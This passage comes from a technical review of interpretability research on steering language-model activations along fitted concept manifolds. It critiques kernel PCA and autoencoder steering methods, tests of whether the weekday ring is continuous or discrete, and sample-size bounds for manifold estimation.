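| Corrigibility | Multiple-choice | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Humour | Open-ended | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |
| Rudeness | Open-ended | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
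| Excitement | Open-ended | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Sadness | Open-ended | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |

Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. It won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones. The table has no error bars. The strength s also measures distance in kernel space for one method and in activation space for the other, so comparing the methods at shifts of equal length would be fairer.

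Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to Curveball steering different regions differently. For corrigibility, they clustered the starting activations and found that each cluster had its own best direction, and that Curveball's shifts fell into distinct groups. The order of the answer options may explain both findings. They shuffled the options, so moving to the matching answer means moving from A to B in about half the questions and from B to A in the rest. If the activations encode the letter, two groups of shifts would appear even in a flat space. This would also fit their observation that multiple-choice concepts show clearer clusters than open-ended ones.

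In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Curveball with 256 reference activations. They found that it had almost no effect at the selected settings, where linear steering worked well. They note that the small sample may have put Curveball at a disadvantage.

Their own method avoids pre-images by moving the activation itself. It scores an activation by its average kernel value with the target samples minus its average with the source samples, then takes a step uphill. For the kernel (x·y + c)², the uphill direction is proportional to

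(S₁ − S₀)x + c(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ is the average of a class and S the average of yyᵀ over its samples y. The second term is the usual linear steering vector. The first depends on x and uses differences in how the two classes spread out. On six multiple-choice behaviours, a quadratic kernel raised the average probability of the target answer from 80.5% with linear steering to 81.5% on Gemma 2 9B, and from 66.3% to 74.0% on Mistral 7B. These gains show that spread can be useful for steering, but two flat clouds can also differ in spread, so they are not evidence of a curved manifold.

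### Measuring curvature with a learned map

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly, using variational autoencoders. These networks compress each activation into a short latent code and then reconstruct it with a decoder, while training pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. The decoder maps the latent space onto a surface in activation space. For 500 random pairs of activations per dataset, they divided the length of the shortest path along this surface by the straight-line distance between the two latent codes. For four concepts, the ratios often differed greatly from 1, and their distributions varied by concept. They interpret these results as evidence against a flat geometry.

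The ratio can't support this conclusion, because its numerator is in units of activation space and its denominator is in units of latent space. If the decoder multiplies every latent distance by five, every ratio is 5 even though the surface is flat. If the decoder stretches some directions more than others, the ratio also varies between pairs. Since training gives the codes a roughly standard spread, much of the ratio may reflect how widely a concept's activations are scattered.

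Dividing by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would fix the units. But a learned surface can still have curvature that the data lack. If a decoder fitted to a flat cloud ripples in the direction of travel, with an amplitude one tenth of the wavelength, paths along it become about 9% longer. Fitting the same autoencoders to samples from a flat Gaussian cloud with the activations' covariance would show how much curvature the fitting itself creates.

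Raval and colleagues train an ensemble of autoencoders independently and average the autoencoders' metrics at the same latent point. Unless something aligns the latent spaces, that point can correspond to a different activation in each autoencoder.

A separate test used spheres with known curvature. Two classes were placed on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, for κ from 0.1 to 20, and a random linear map embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions. Curveball moved points at least as close to the target class as linear steering did in 72.9% of conditions. For κ above 10, its steered points also stayed about three times closer to the training samples.

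The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the radius ranged from 0.5 to 100, so before the embedding the noise in any direction was at most 2% of the radius. For the weekday ring in web text, the noise is about 46% of the radius, or 16% without the shift that all seven days share. Relative to its radius, even the most sharply curved sphere therefore had at most an eighth of the weekday ring's noise.

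The choice of inverse also favoured Curveball. For the spheres, Raval and colleagues used a weighted average of training samples, which stays within the region those samples span however large the step. Linear steering has no such limit, and its steps reached a length of 20, while the smallest sphere was 1 across before the embedding. Unless the embedding enlarged that sphere greatly, the longest linear steps overshot the target. Taking the linear step and then averaging nearby training samples would show whether kernel PCA contributes anything beyond the averaging.

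### An autoencoder trained on the model's outputs

Neither kernel PCA nor these autoencoders use the model's outputs to decide which activations are alike. Oozeer and colleagues, who include three of Curveball's authors, reason that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar outputs. The version of their autoencoder that steered successfully takes all 4,096 numbers at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and returns a latent code with as many coordinates as there are possible answers. For every pair of prompts, they compute the Hellinger distance dᵢⱼ between the model's output distributions over those answers, plus an "other" category. The main part of the training objective is to minimize the average of

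(‖E(hᵢ) − E(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² · exp(−0.1dᵢⱼ),

where h is an activation and E the encoder. Other terms reward accurate reconstruction and a match to the outputs at individual points. The exponential factor should give nearby pairs more weight, but Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the factor only varies between 0.90 and 1. The fit is global in practice.

To steer, they look for the path between two centroids that minimizes

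Σ √(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²),

where Δ is the step from one point on the path to the next and J holds the encoder's derivatives at that point. Steps that change the latent code are expensive, and other steps cost little because ε is small. The search starts from a straight line and adjusts the points between the two fixed ends.

The table compares this method with the straight line and a spline through labelled averages. Energy measures how far the steered outputs are from the model's usual ones. The last column gives the share of in-between answers that become the model's top answer somewhere on the path.

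| Task | Energy: line / spline / autoencoder (lower is more natural) | Probability of the target at the end: line and spline / autoencoder | In-between answers reached: spline / autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 / 0.101 / 0.009 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 37% / 63% |
| Months | 0.112 / 0.115 / 0.046 | 0.13 / 0.47 | 82% / 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 / 0.023 / 0.035 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 59% / 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 / 0.208 / 0.531 | 0.14 / 0.79 | 95% / 14% |

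The autoencoder's outputs are much more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. The objective may partly explain this. The shortest path between two output distributions is a crossfade, in which the probability of age 20 falls while that of age 70 rises, and nothing in the objective rewards passing through 45. That would explain why few intermediate ages appear. But a clean crossfade between two non-overlapping distributions would give an energy of only about 0.1, so something else must also be wrong on ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be undertrained.

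The higher target probability is not evidence for the learned geometry, because every path ends at a fixed centroid and the score there does not depend on the route. The autoencoder's path replaces all 4,096 numbers of the activation, whereas the line and the spline replace only 64 principal components and leave the rest unchanged, a mismatch that Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge. A straight line between the same full centroids would reach the same target probability, and it might also produce some of the gain in naturalness.

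The missing straight line also weakens their check on the encoder. For weekdays, they replaced the encoder with a direct calculation of how each step would change the model's outputs, made by differentiating through the remaining layers. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and both had an energy of 0.0085. This agreement could mean that the encoder is an excellent substitute, or that neither search moved far from the straight line where both began.

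The weekday encoder has more than two million weights. Oozeer and colleagues trained it on 823 activations and held out another 206 to decide when to stop training. These 1,029 activations come from 49 questions, each in 21 wordings. Since 823 is not a multiple of 21, at least one question has wordings in both sets, and a random split would divide the wordings of nearly every question. The held-out error is therefore weak evidence of how well the encoder works on new questions. They trained one encoder per task for these results, so the very small p-values they report are based on differences between pairs of endpoints and do not account for variation between training runs.

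### What the analyst has to choose

| | Curveball | Output-trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two contrasting classes | A list of possible answers, but no label for each prompt |
| Activations count as close if | Their polynomial features are similar | The model's output distributions are similar |
| Path | A straight step in kernel space, which the inverse may bend | The shortest route according to the encoder |
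| Main settings | Kernel degree, scale and constant; number of components; inverse; strength | Network size; latent dimension; loss weights; ε; search method; random seed |

Neither method requires the analyst to put the values in order or to choose between a line and a loop. But the settings can have a similar influence. With a scale γ, the quadratic kernel becomes

(γx·y + c)² = c² + 2cγ x·y + γ²(x·y)².

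When γx·y is much smaller than c, the last term is negligible and kernel PCA is almost ordinary PCA. When γx·y is much larger than c, the squared terms dominate. Raval and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.001 to 5 and chose the settings that best reconstructed the activations. This criterion favours whatever varies most, whether or not it relates to the concept. Squaring makes the imbalance worse, since a direction with three times the spread of another has nine times the spread in its squared feature. If the activations vary more with the hour than with the weekday, a quadratic kernel will favour the hour even more than PCA does.

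The autoencoder is less exposed to this problem because variation that does not affect the answer does not affect its target distances. But it requires a concept whose values the model can express in its next token. Curveball can be applied to sycophancy or power-seeking, but with only two classes, there are no intermediate values for checking the path between them.

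## The view that the fitted curve only joins separate states

Every method so far fills in the stretches between samples, whether with a cubic polynomial, a chain of neighbours or a decoder network. The continuous manifold assumption, as Gupta and colleagues call it, is that these stretches represent meaningful values of the concept. If it is correct, ordinary inputs should sometimes produce activations on the stretches, and those activations should affect the model as an intermediate value of the concept would.

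To check both, they rebuilt the weekday spline of Wurgaft and colleagues and concluded that the model has seven separate states that lie in a circle. Goodfire also describes the model's weekday outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted to them, so the dispute is only about the path.

### Steps at layer 2, a slope at layer 28

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They replaced the activation a with

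x = a + s(u) − c,

where c is the centroid of the day in the prompt and s(u) is a point on the spline. This shifts the day and keeps whatever else the activation holds about the sentence. They then moved u around the ring in equal steps and recorded how far each step moved the model's output and its later activations.

Equal steering steps had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed near a day but changed quickly between two days, so the total distance it travelled rose like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother slope. The contrast between slow and fast stretches also grew from layer to layer after the intervention, which means the network's processing produces the staircase pattern.

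The same difference appeared on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. That test compared the weekday token at layer 2 with the answer position at layer 28, so it changed the token as well as the depth. Token and depth are hard to separate because at layer 2 the answer position holds no information about the day, and by layer 22 steering the weekday token no longer changes the answer. Still, the original smooth result is weak evidence for continuity. The last few layers turn activations into probabilities fairly directly, so steering along almost any gradual path there would change the probabilities gradually.

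### What a plateau might reveal

A second test relies on activation plateaus, which are ranges where changing an early activation barely changes the model's final activation. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. They moved one prompt's activation after the first layer towards the other's, and measured how far the model's final activation moved. With prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the final activation stayed almost still, jumped, and then stayed almost still again. In untrained models it moved at a nearly constant rate instead, and the jumps grew sharper with training and with model size. Most of the model families they tested showed this pattern, with Gemma a notable exception.

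Plateaus seem to surround the activations that a model really produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder directions lack them. Low sensitivity could therefore mark the places that real inputs occupy. If so, sensitivity should stay low all the way around a continuous weekday ring, but should dip at seven points if the weekdays are separate states.

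Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. They computed it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre of the ring. Its norm, which combines the response to small changes in every direction, had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at the days themselves.

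| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The argument from plateaus depends mainly on the bottom row, where the effect is small. Llama is 12% more sensitive between days than at the days themselves, and GPT-2 XL is only 1% more sensitive. If the arcs between days consisted of activations the model does not normally produce, one would expect a larger difference.

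Nearly all the contrast lies along the ring, and even there the change from one day to the next is gradual. If sensitivity along the ring varies as a sine wave, a peak-to-trough ratio of 3.71 puts 68% of the change between two days in the middle half of the arc between them. An even slope would put 50% there, and a perfect switch would put 100%. For GPT-2 XL the figure is 55%.

The contrast along the ring may still be the better evidence for separate states, for a reason unrelated to where real activations lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, interpret plateaus as a form of noise removal. If a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, each concept adds a little noise along the directions of others, and later layers have to suppress that noise while passing on the signal. The network should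 then respond more to a change along one concept's direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

They tested this in six models by rotating early activations towards pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender. They modelled the response as a function of

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the change along each direction and the weights w allow for differences in sensitivity. If p = 2, no direction is special. Random directions and principal components gave p ≈ 2, and directions taken from contrasting prompts gave about 2.3. At that value, an equal mixture of two directions has to be about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. The preference is consistent but slight.

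If later layers also damp small shifts along the ring near each day, they discard information that a continuous code would keep there. A model that used position on the ring to distinguish early Tuesday from late Tuesday would need to preserve those shifts.

Steps alone are weak evidence for this view, though, because plateaus are so common. Janiak and colleagues found them on paths between most unrelated prompts, so the weekday spline may just behave like any other path between two real activations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to their spline. Their grid shows that moving the arcs inwards or outwards would not remove it, but a curve that bends in some other direction might avoid it.

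The day names explain part of the pattern. Steering around the ring changes their scores more than those of other tokens, even in sentences where the model gives them only 2% of the next-token probability. When Gupta and colleagues removed all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output, the signal shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most regularly were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than a random token's.

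### Looking for the time of day

The best earlier evidence for a continuous ring comes from Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the day before and "very late" moved it towards the day after. The ring could therefore represent times within each day as well as the days themselves.

On such a clock, each day would occupy about 51°, with midnight about 26° from noon. Gupta and colleagues put clock times and weekdays into the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." and measured how far each time moved the Llama activation from its day's centroid. Early hours shifted it back and late hours shifted it forward, but by 6.3° at most, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

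They then checked whether the model uses the small part inside the plane. The prompts stopped just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they calculated the expected hour from the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time. If position along the ring encodes the time of day, moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day should change the hour by 12. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, with the part along the ring removed, made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on the direction. Moving it in a random direction had almost no effect.

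This is the most convincing of the sceptics' tests because it includes an intervention that works. Llama encodes the time of day almost entirely off the ring. The experiment did not use Mistral, the model in which Engels and colleagues saw the shifts, but their plots showed only that the shifts exist, and they did not test whether Mistral uses them to determine the time of day.

### Doubt between two days

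Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty. When a model is uncertain whether the day is Monday or Tuesday, its activation could lie between the two, which would explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw probability shift gradually from one day to the other. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other.

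As the split became more even, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, along the spoke of one of the two days. When the days were two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Most activations switched to the other spoke once the prompt made the other day more likely. Gupta and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, since the average of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster would fall between them even if no single activation did. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

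But the choice of days weakens this test. The clusters separate cleanly only for days two or three apart, and it was never plausible that the model would represent doubt along the arc between those days. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Wednesday, for example, is Tuesday, which the prompt excludes. The arc is a sensible place to represent doubt only between adjacent days, but their spokes are too close together to tell the clusters apart. The experiment shows that radius can reflect confidence, but it leaves the arcs between adjacent days largely untested.

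### Where ordinary text falls

In the last search, Gupta and colleagues made no assumption about what the arcs might mean. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it. The projection looked like a continuous smear.

Removing the shift shared by all seven days reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii and left seven distinct clusters. Subtracting an average always removes some variation, but the scatter would have fallen only to about 0.60 if the preceding text had shifted each day independently. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts the ring as a whole, without rotating it or pushing one day towards the next.

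This rules out one way that activations could fill the arcs between days, in which the words before "Tuesday" make it a more Monday-like Tuesday. It cannot rule out others, because every excerpt ends in one of seven words, and that selection should produce something close to seven clusters. Phrases such as "midweek" or "the night before the weekend" are more likely to produce activations between two days, if any text does, but the sample excludes activations at such words.

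Getting good text by steering to the arcs also does not rule out this view, because a model that rounds every position to the nearest day would still write fluently about days. *MAxBench* draws random positions from the whole weekday spline, including the arcs, mixes each into a middle or late layer, and has another model grade the responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the spline scored 1.71 out of 2 for a combination of fluency, relevance, variety and following instructions, and 1.69 when the researchers withheld some days from the fit. Several methods that sample from a flat subspace around the average weekday, without a curve, scored between 1.75 and 1.81.

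### Adding days without the weekday circle

A model need not calculate with a ring in its activations, even if the ring is fully continuous. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama answers "What day is three days after Friday?" by ordinary addition, not by rotating three places around the weekday circle. All twelve researchers also worked on the manifold-steering paper, so the result does not come from opponents of the geometric view.

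Feucht and colleagues located the calculation by learning small subspaces of the activation that they could swap between prompts. For example, swapping the subspace for the starting month should turn "two months after April" into "two months after October" and change the answer to December. Swapping the inputs almost always worked before the middle of layer 18. After that, swapping the inputs largely failed and swapping the answer succeeded, so the model combines the inputs at that point. This happens at the final token, but they could not reliably find a circle of weekdays or months there until layers 22 to 25.

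At layer 18, they found a number. When they transferred the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14 (or sometimes 114), because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. Over 60% of these transfers gave the predicted sum, and none gave a month. Transferring the subspace from 6 + 8 into a month question gave February. The model also keeps 9 and 21 distinct at this stage, though both lead to September.

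The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block, perform most of this addition for weekdays, months, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

The weekday ring is still relevant. Engels and colleagues changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by moving the day in the question around its circle in early layers, so the models can read the starting day from the ring. The curve at layer 28 comes after the sum and represents the answer. The finding undermines the step from "steering along this curve changes the output" to "the model reasons by moving along this curve". It applies so far to one model and to questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the model turns 14 back into February.

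### Concepts with real values in between

Gupta and colleagues' result covers only the weekday ring, which is close to the worst case for a continuous manifold. They say that a concept with only a discrete set of values may be especially likely to look discrete, and they suggest testing colour next.

Colour has the advantage that text can specify values without naming them, using six-character web codes that distinguish 16.7 million colours. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between average activations for different values of such concepts and saw smooth changes when the model had to name a colour from its code or describe a temperature in words. They did not check for plateaus, so it is unclear whether the arcs would pass the test that the weekday ring failed.

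Images can supply intermediate colours directly. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gave a vision-language model 11 images that fade from yellow through orange to red, and the internal representations moved gradually from one end to the other, although training on language could have collapsed them into named categories. The representations followed a straight line in the plane of the two end colours, so the result supports continuity but not a curve. The experiment also did not include an intervention on the model to test whether it uses the intermediate positions.

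Whole numbers are less suitable than they seem, because a task that requires telling 7 from 8 favours separate states. Two of the 28 addition neurons separate odd sums from even ones, and without them the model's answers blur into neighbouring numbers. The ages that Wurgaft and colleagues used may also favour separate states. The car in their video model has a continuous position, and steering moved it smoothly. But only a recurrent unit and a decoder lie between the steered activation and the picture, so steps like those that build up over 26 layers in Llama have little chance to form.

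The most promising test case is the belief that Sarfati and colleagues studied, a model's estimate of the average of a list of numbers. The estimate can take any value, and they chose to place the knots at means 50 apart. Someone could fit the spline through the average activations for arbitrary means, such as 337 and 391, and repeat the sensitivity measurements from an early layer. Dips at those knots would have to come from the fitting, since 337 has no special status in the model. If sensitivity stayed level, that would suggest that the seven dips on the weekday ring come from the weekdays themselves. So far, the evidence for continuity here comes only from reading the estimate with probes, and nobody appears to have published a test of how the model responds between knots.

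## How many samples a fit needs, with and without labels

Every test of the arcs starts from estimated knots, so its result depends on how precisely the prompts determine them. For a labelled fit, a researcher can use an easily measured scatter to calculate how many prompts are needed. For an unlabelled fit, the theory mostly shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows, without giving the size of the error.

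### The error of a centroid

Suppose a researcher runs n prompts that all have the value Wednesday. In the sampling model, each activation is yᵢ = g + εᵢ, where g is the true point for Wednesday and εᵢ is the effect of one particular context. The centroid misses g by the average of the εᵢ, and its expected squared error is

E‖(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[εᵢ · εⱼ] = V/n.

If the contexts are independent, the terms with i ≠ j vanish and the typical (root mean square) error is √(V/n), where V is the noise variance summed over all coordinates. This holds whatever the shape of the noise.

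Gupta and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.65 ring radii for web text. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 radii, an eighteenth of the distance between neighbouring days, therefore takes (0.65/0.05)² = 169 contexts per day, or 1,183 prompts for the week. If the researcher uses the same contexts for all seven days, only the remaining scatter of 0.23 radii distorts the ring, so 22 contexts are enough, or 154 prompts.

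The smaller design determines the ring's shape but not its centre, which would still be off by about 0.13 radii. This error cancels when Gupta and colleagues steer, because they add the difference between two points on the ring, but it matters when Wurgaft and colleagues replace an activation with a point on the curve.

The calculation assumes that contexts are independent, but prompts written from one template are not. If half the noise variance comes from the template, averaging 20 prompts from it reduces the noise only as much as 1.9 independent prompts would, and adding more can't bring that above two. Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentence templates for every day, which is a better basis for the estimate. If these sentences scatter about as much as web text does, the typical error in the ring's shape is 0.05 radii.

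Wurgaft and colleagues compute each centroid by averaging over prompts, using seven for each weekday and month, about ten for each age and two for each letter. If the prompts were independent draws from a wider set of questions, the standard error of a centroid would be 71% of the standard deviation across prompts for a letter and 38% for a weekday. The weekday prompts cover every increment from one to seven, so those centroids have no sampling error for that template. A different wording could move them by an unknown amount.

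The calculation also assumes equal scatter for every value. A day with twice the variance needs twice as many contexts to be estimated equally well. Even with equal scatter, the Hausdorff distance depends on the worst of the seven centroids, which will be further off than a typical one. With Gaussian noise in the plane, the largest of seven squared errors is on average 2.6 times the mean, so keeping the worst centroid's error to 0.05 radii takes 2.6 times as many contexts.

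### Telling an arc from a chord

Between two knots, a spline differs from a straight segment only by the height of the arc. For k evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, this height is at most

1 − cos(π/k) ≈ π²/(2k²),

which is 0.099 for seven points and 0.034 for twelve. If the centroid error is larger than this, the arc and the chord are closer together than the uncertainty about where the knots lie, and a plot of the fit can't show which is right. Doubling the number of knots cuts the height to a quarter, so it takes 16 times as many contexts per knot to see the curvature.

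A spline can still be the better estimate when the arc is too small to see. Halfway between two knots, the straight segment is the average of two centroids, so its error variance is half that of a centroid, compared with 76% for the spline, as calculated earlier. But the segment misses the circle by the full height of the arc, while a spline through exact knots misses it by only 0.002 radii for seven points. The spline is therefore more accurate until the centroid error reaches about twice the arc's height, which is 0.195 radii for seven points and 0.067 for twelve.

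The table gives the number of contexts needed per knot. The rows for twelve points assume that months scatter as much relative to their ring as weekdays do relative to theirs, which nobody seems to have measured.

| Aim | Different contexts for each value (scatter 0.65) | Same contexts for all values (scatter 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical centroid error of 0.05 radii | 169 | 22 |
| Error of 0.05 radii for the worst of seven centroids | 439 | 55 |
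| Centroid error below the arc's height, 7 points | 44 | 6 |
| Centroid error below the arc's height, 12 points | 364 | 46 |
| Spline more accurate than segments, 7 points | 12 | 2 |
| Spline more accurate than segments, 12 points | 94 | 12 |

A researcher with access to web text can easily collect this many samples. But these numbers are calculated for a true curve that is a circle, and they include only errors within the plane. V grows with every coordinate included, so the total error in a full layer is larger.

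### Labels without repeats

Some concepts have too many values for any one to recur often. For example, the mean of a list of numbers can be 337.2 in one prompt and 391.8 in the next. The researcher then has to average over neighbouring values, which adds the same inward bias as smoothing a principal curve.

Suppose n evenly spaced labels cover a circle and the researcher averages over an angle θ. The bias is about θ²/24 radii, and the variance is 2πV/(nθ), where V is the variance of the scatter. With a scatter of 0.65 radii and a target error of 0.05, the best θ is 42° and the fit needs about 1,800 samples around the whole circle, compared with 1,183 for seven fixed days.

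Fitting a curve needs more data than estimating a fixed list of values, and the gap widens as the target error gets smaller. With the best window, the curve's error shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many samples, compared with four times for the fixed list. For a manifold of dimension d, the error shrinks as n^(−2/(4 + d)), so halving it in 20 dimensions takes 4,096 times as many. Labels remove the need to estimate each sample's position, but covering a high-dimensional manifold still takes many samples.

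### The best that any unlabelled method can do

Statisticians judge unlabelled fits by the minimax rate. A method's worst-case error is its expected Hausdorff distance from the true manifold, for the manifold and sampling distribution on which it does worst. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve with n samples, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as n grows. A method is minimax optimal if, for large n, its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the minimax risk (Aamari and Levrard, 2015, *Stability and Minimax Optimality of Tangential Delaunay Complexes for Manifold Reconstruction*).

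The number of samples a fit needs depends heavily on the noise. *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* shows that without noise, the error from n samples shrinks as n^(−2/d) for a manifold of dimension d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Stray points spread evenly through the space do little harm; if half the samples are stray, the fit needs about twice as many. With Gaussian noise, the same paper proves that no method's error can shrink faster than 1/log n. For bounded noise perpendicular to the manifold, Genovese and colleagues had earlier found a rate of n^(−2/(2+d)).

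All these limits come from comparing two manifolds that are hard to tell apart. One is a flat sheet, and the other is the same sheet with a smooth bump of height γ. Because the reach has a lower limit, the sheet can't bend sharply. The bump must therefore be at least about √γ wide in every direction, so it covers an area proportional to γ^(d/2).

Without noise, a sample can distinguish the sheets only if it lands on the bump. The expected number of such samples is proportional to nγ^(d/2). If γ is much smaller than n^(−2/d), there will probably be none, and any method can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error of γ, so no method can have a worst-case error below order γ.

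Bounded perpendicular noise spreads the samples through a band around each sheet. The two bands overlap almost completely, even above the bump, and differ only in slivers of thickness γ at their edges. The chance that a sample lands in a sliver is proportional to γ · γ^(d/2), which gives the slower rate of n^(−2/(2+d)). Le Cam's lemma turns this reasoning into a proof.

For a curve, the second rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8 times as much data. For a 20-dimensional manifold, it takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much. Xu and colleagues estimated between 15 and 23 dimensions for personas, so halving the error there would take about 360 to 5,800 times as much data. The exponent does not depend on the ambient dimension D.

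The n^(−2/3) error without labels shrinks faster than the n^(−1/2) error of a labelled average, even though labels can only add information. This happens because the noise in this model stops abruptly at a fixed distance. Samples near a sharp edge locate it very precisely, and averaging does not exploit that precision. For example, if numbers are spread evenly over an interval of known length, the error of the midpoint between the smallest and the largest shrinks as 1/n, while the error of the mean of all the numbers shrinks as 1/√n. The noise in activations is a sum of many other concepts, and there is no reason to expect it to have a sharp edge.

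### Why Gaussian noise is so much worse

For Gaussian noise, the proof uses a pair of mirror-image wavy manifolds. The waves have height γ and, because curvature is limited, a wavelength of about √γ. Gaussian blurring with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). Since ω is proportional to 1/√γ, the difference between the two blurred clouds shrinks exponentially in 1/γ, and the number of samples needed to detect it grows exponentially in 1/γ. Halving the error therefore squares the number of samples needed, for example from 1,000 to a million. Knowing the exact noise distribution does not help, because the proof already assumes it is known.

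A ripple on the weekday ring might have seven waves around the circle, such as a slight bulge at each day. At the noise level of web text (σ ≈ 0.46 radii), blurring leaves less than 1% of this ripple's signal, so detecting it takes over 10,000 times as many samples as it would without blurring. At σ ≈ 0.16, which an unlabelled method cannot reach, about half the signal survives, and detection takes three to four times as many samples as it would without blurring.

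### What practical methods guarantee

The estimators used to prove that these rates are achievable are often impossible to run. Genovese and colleagues reach n^(−2/(2+d)) with an estimator meant only to complete the proof. They also describe a very simple estimator, but its error bound shrinks as (log n/n)^(1/D), which depends on the ambient dimension D.

Aamari and Levrard built a computable method that reaches the noise-free rate. It estimates the manifold's local direction around each sample by PCA, then connects neighbouring samples into a surface. The guarantee requires noise no larger than a constant times (log n/n)^(2/d), which is 0.00005 times that constant for a curve (d = 1) and 1,000 samples. This limit shrinks as the number of samples grows. They note that the method may do poorly with more noise, because its surface passes through the raw samples, and that averaging nearby samples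 first might then work better.

Estimating the density ridge, the crest along which the data are densest, avoids the 1/log n limit. *Nonparametric ridge estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2012) estimates the ridge of the noisy density instead of the manifold underneath. The error in estimating the ridge falls as a power of n, but the ridge itself can differ from the manifold by up to the order of σ² log(1/σ), a bias that more data cannot remove.

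That power depends on the bandwidth h, the width of the bump placed on each sample. *Algorithms for ridge estimation with convergence guarantees* (2021) gives the error as

√(log n / (n h^(D+4))) + h²,

where the first term comes from having few samples within each bump and the second from smoothing. The two are equal when h^(D+8) = log n/n, and the error is then of order (log n/n)^(2/(D+8)).

The upper bound on the error falls more slowly with sample size when the ambient dimension is higher. Going from 1,000 samples to a million lowers the bound by 71% in a plane, but by only 16% in the 64 dimensions that Wurgaft and colleagues keep after PCA. A ridge may do better than the bound on easy data, but in 64 dimensions the bound guarantees very little.

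Kégl and colleagues prove an error bound whose exponent does not depend on dimension. They fit a chain of k segments with limited total length to n samples, and measure how much its average squared distance from new data exceeds that of the best curve of the same length. Using only k segments adds an amount proportional to 1/k to this excess, and estimating them from the samples adds an amount proportional to √(k/n). Choosing k in proportion to n^(1/3) balances the two, and the excess then shrinks as n^(−1/3).

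Halving the excess loss therefore takes eight times the data. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the chain's distance from the best curve, so halving that distance requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter, which takes 64 times the data. The ambient dimension also affects the constant in front of the rate.

The table compares how much more data each kind of fit needs to halve its error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

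| Fit | Error shrinks as | Curve (d = 1) | 20-dimensional manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, fixed list of values | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
| Labelled, values that never repeat | n^(−2/(4+d)) | 5.7 times | 4,096 times |
| Unlabelled, no noise | n^(−2/d) | 1.4 times | 1,024 times |
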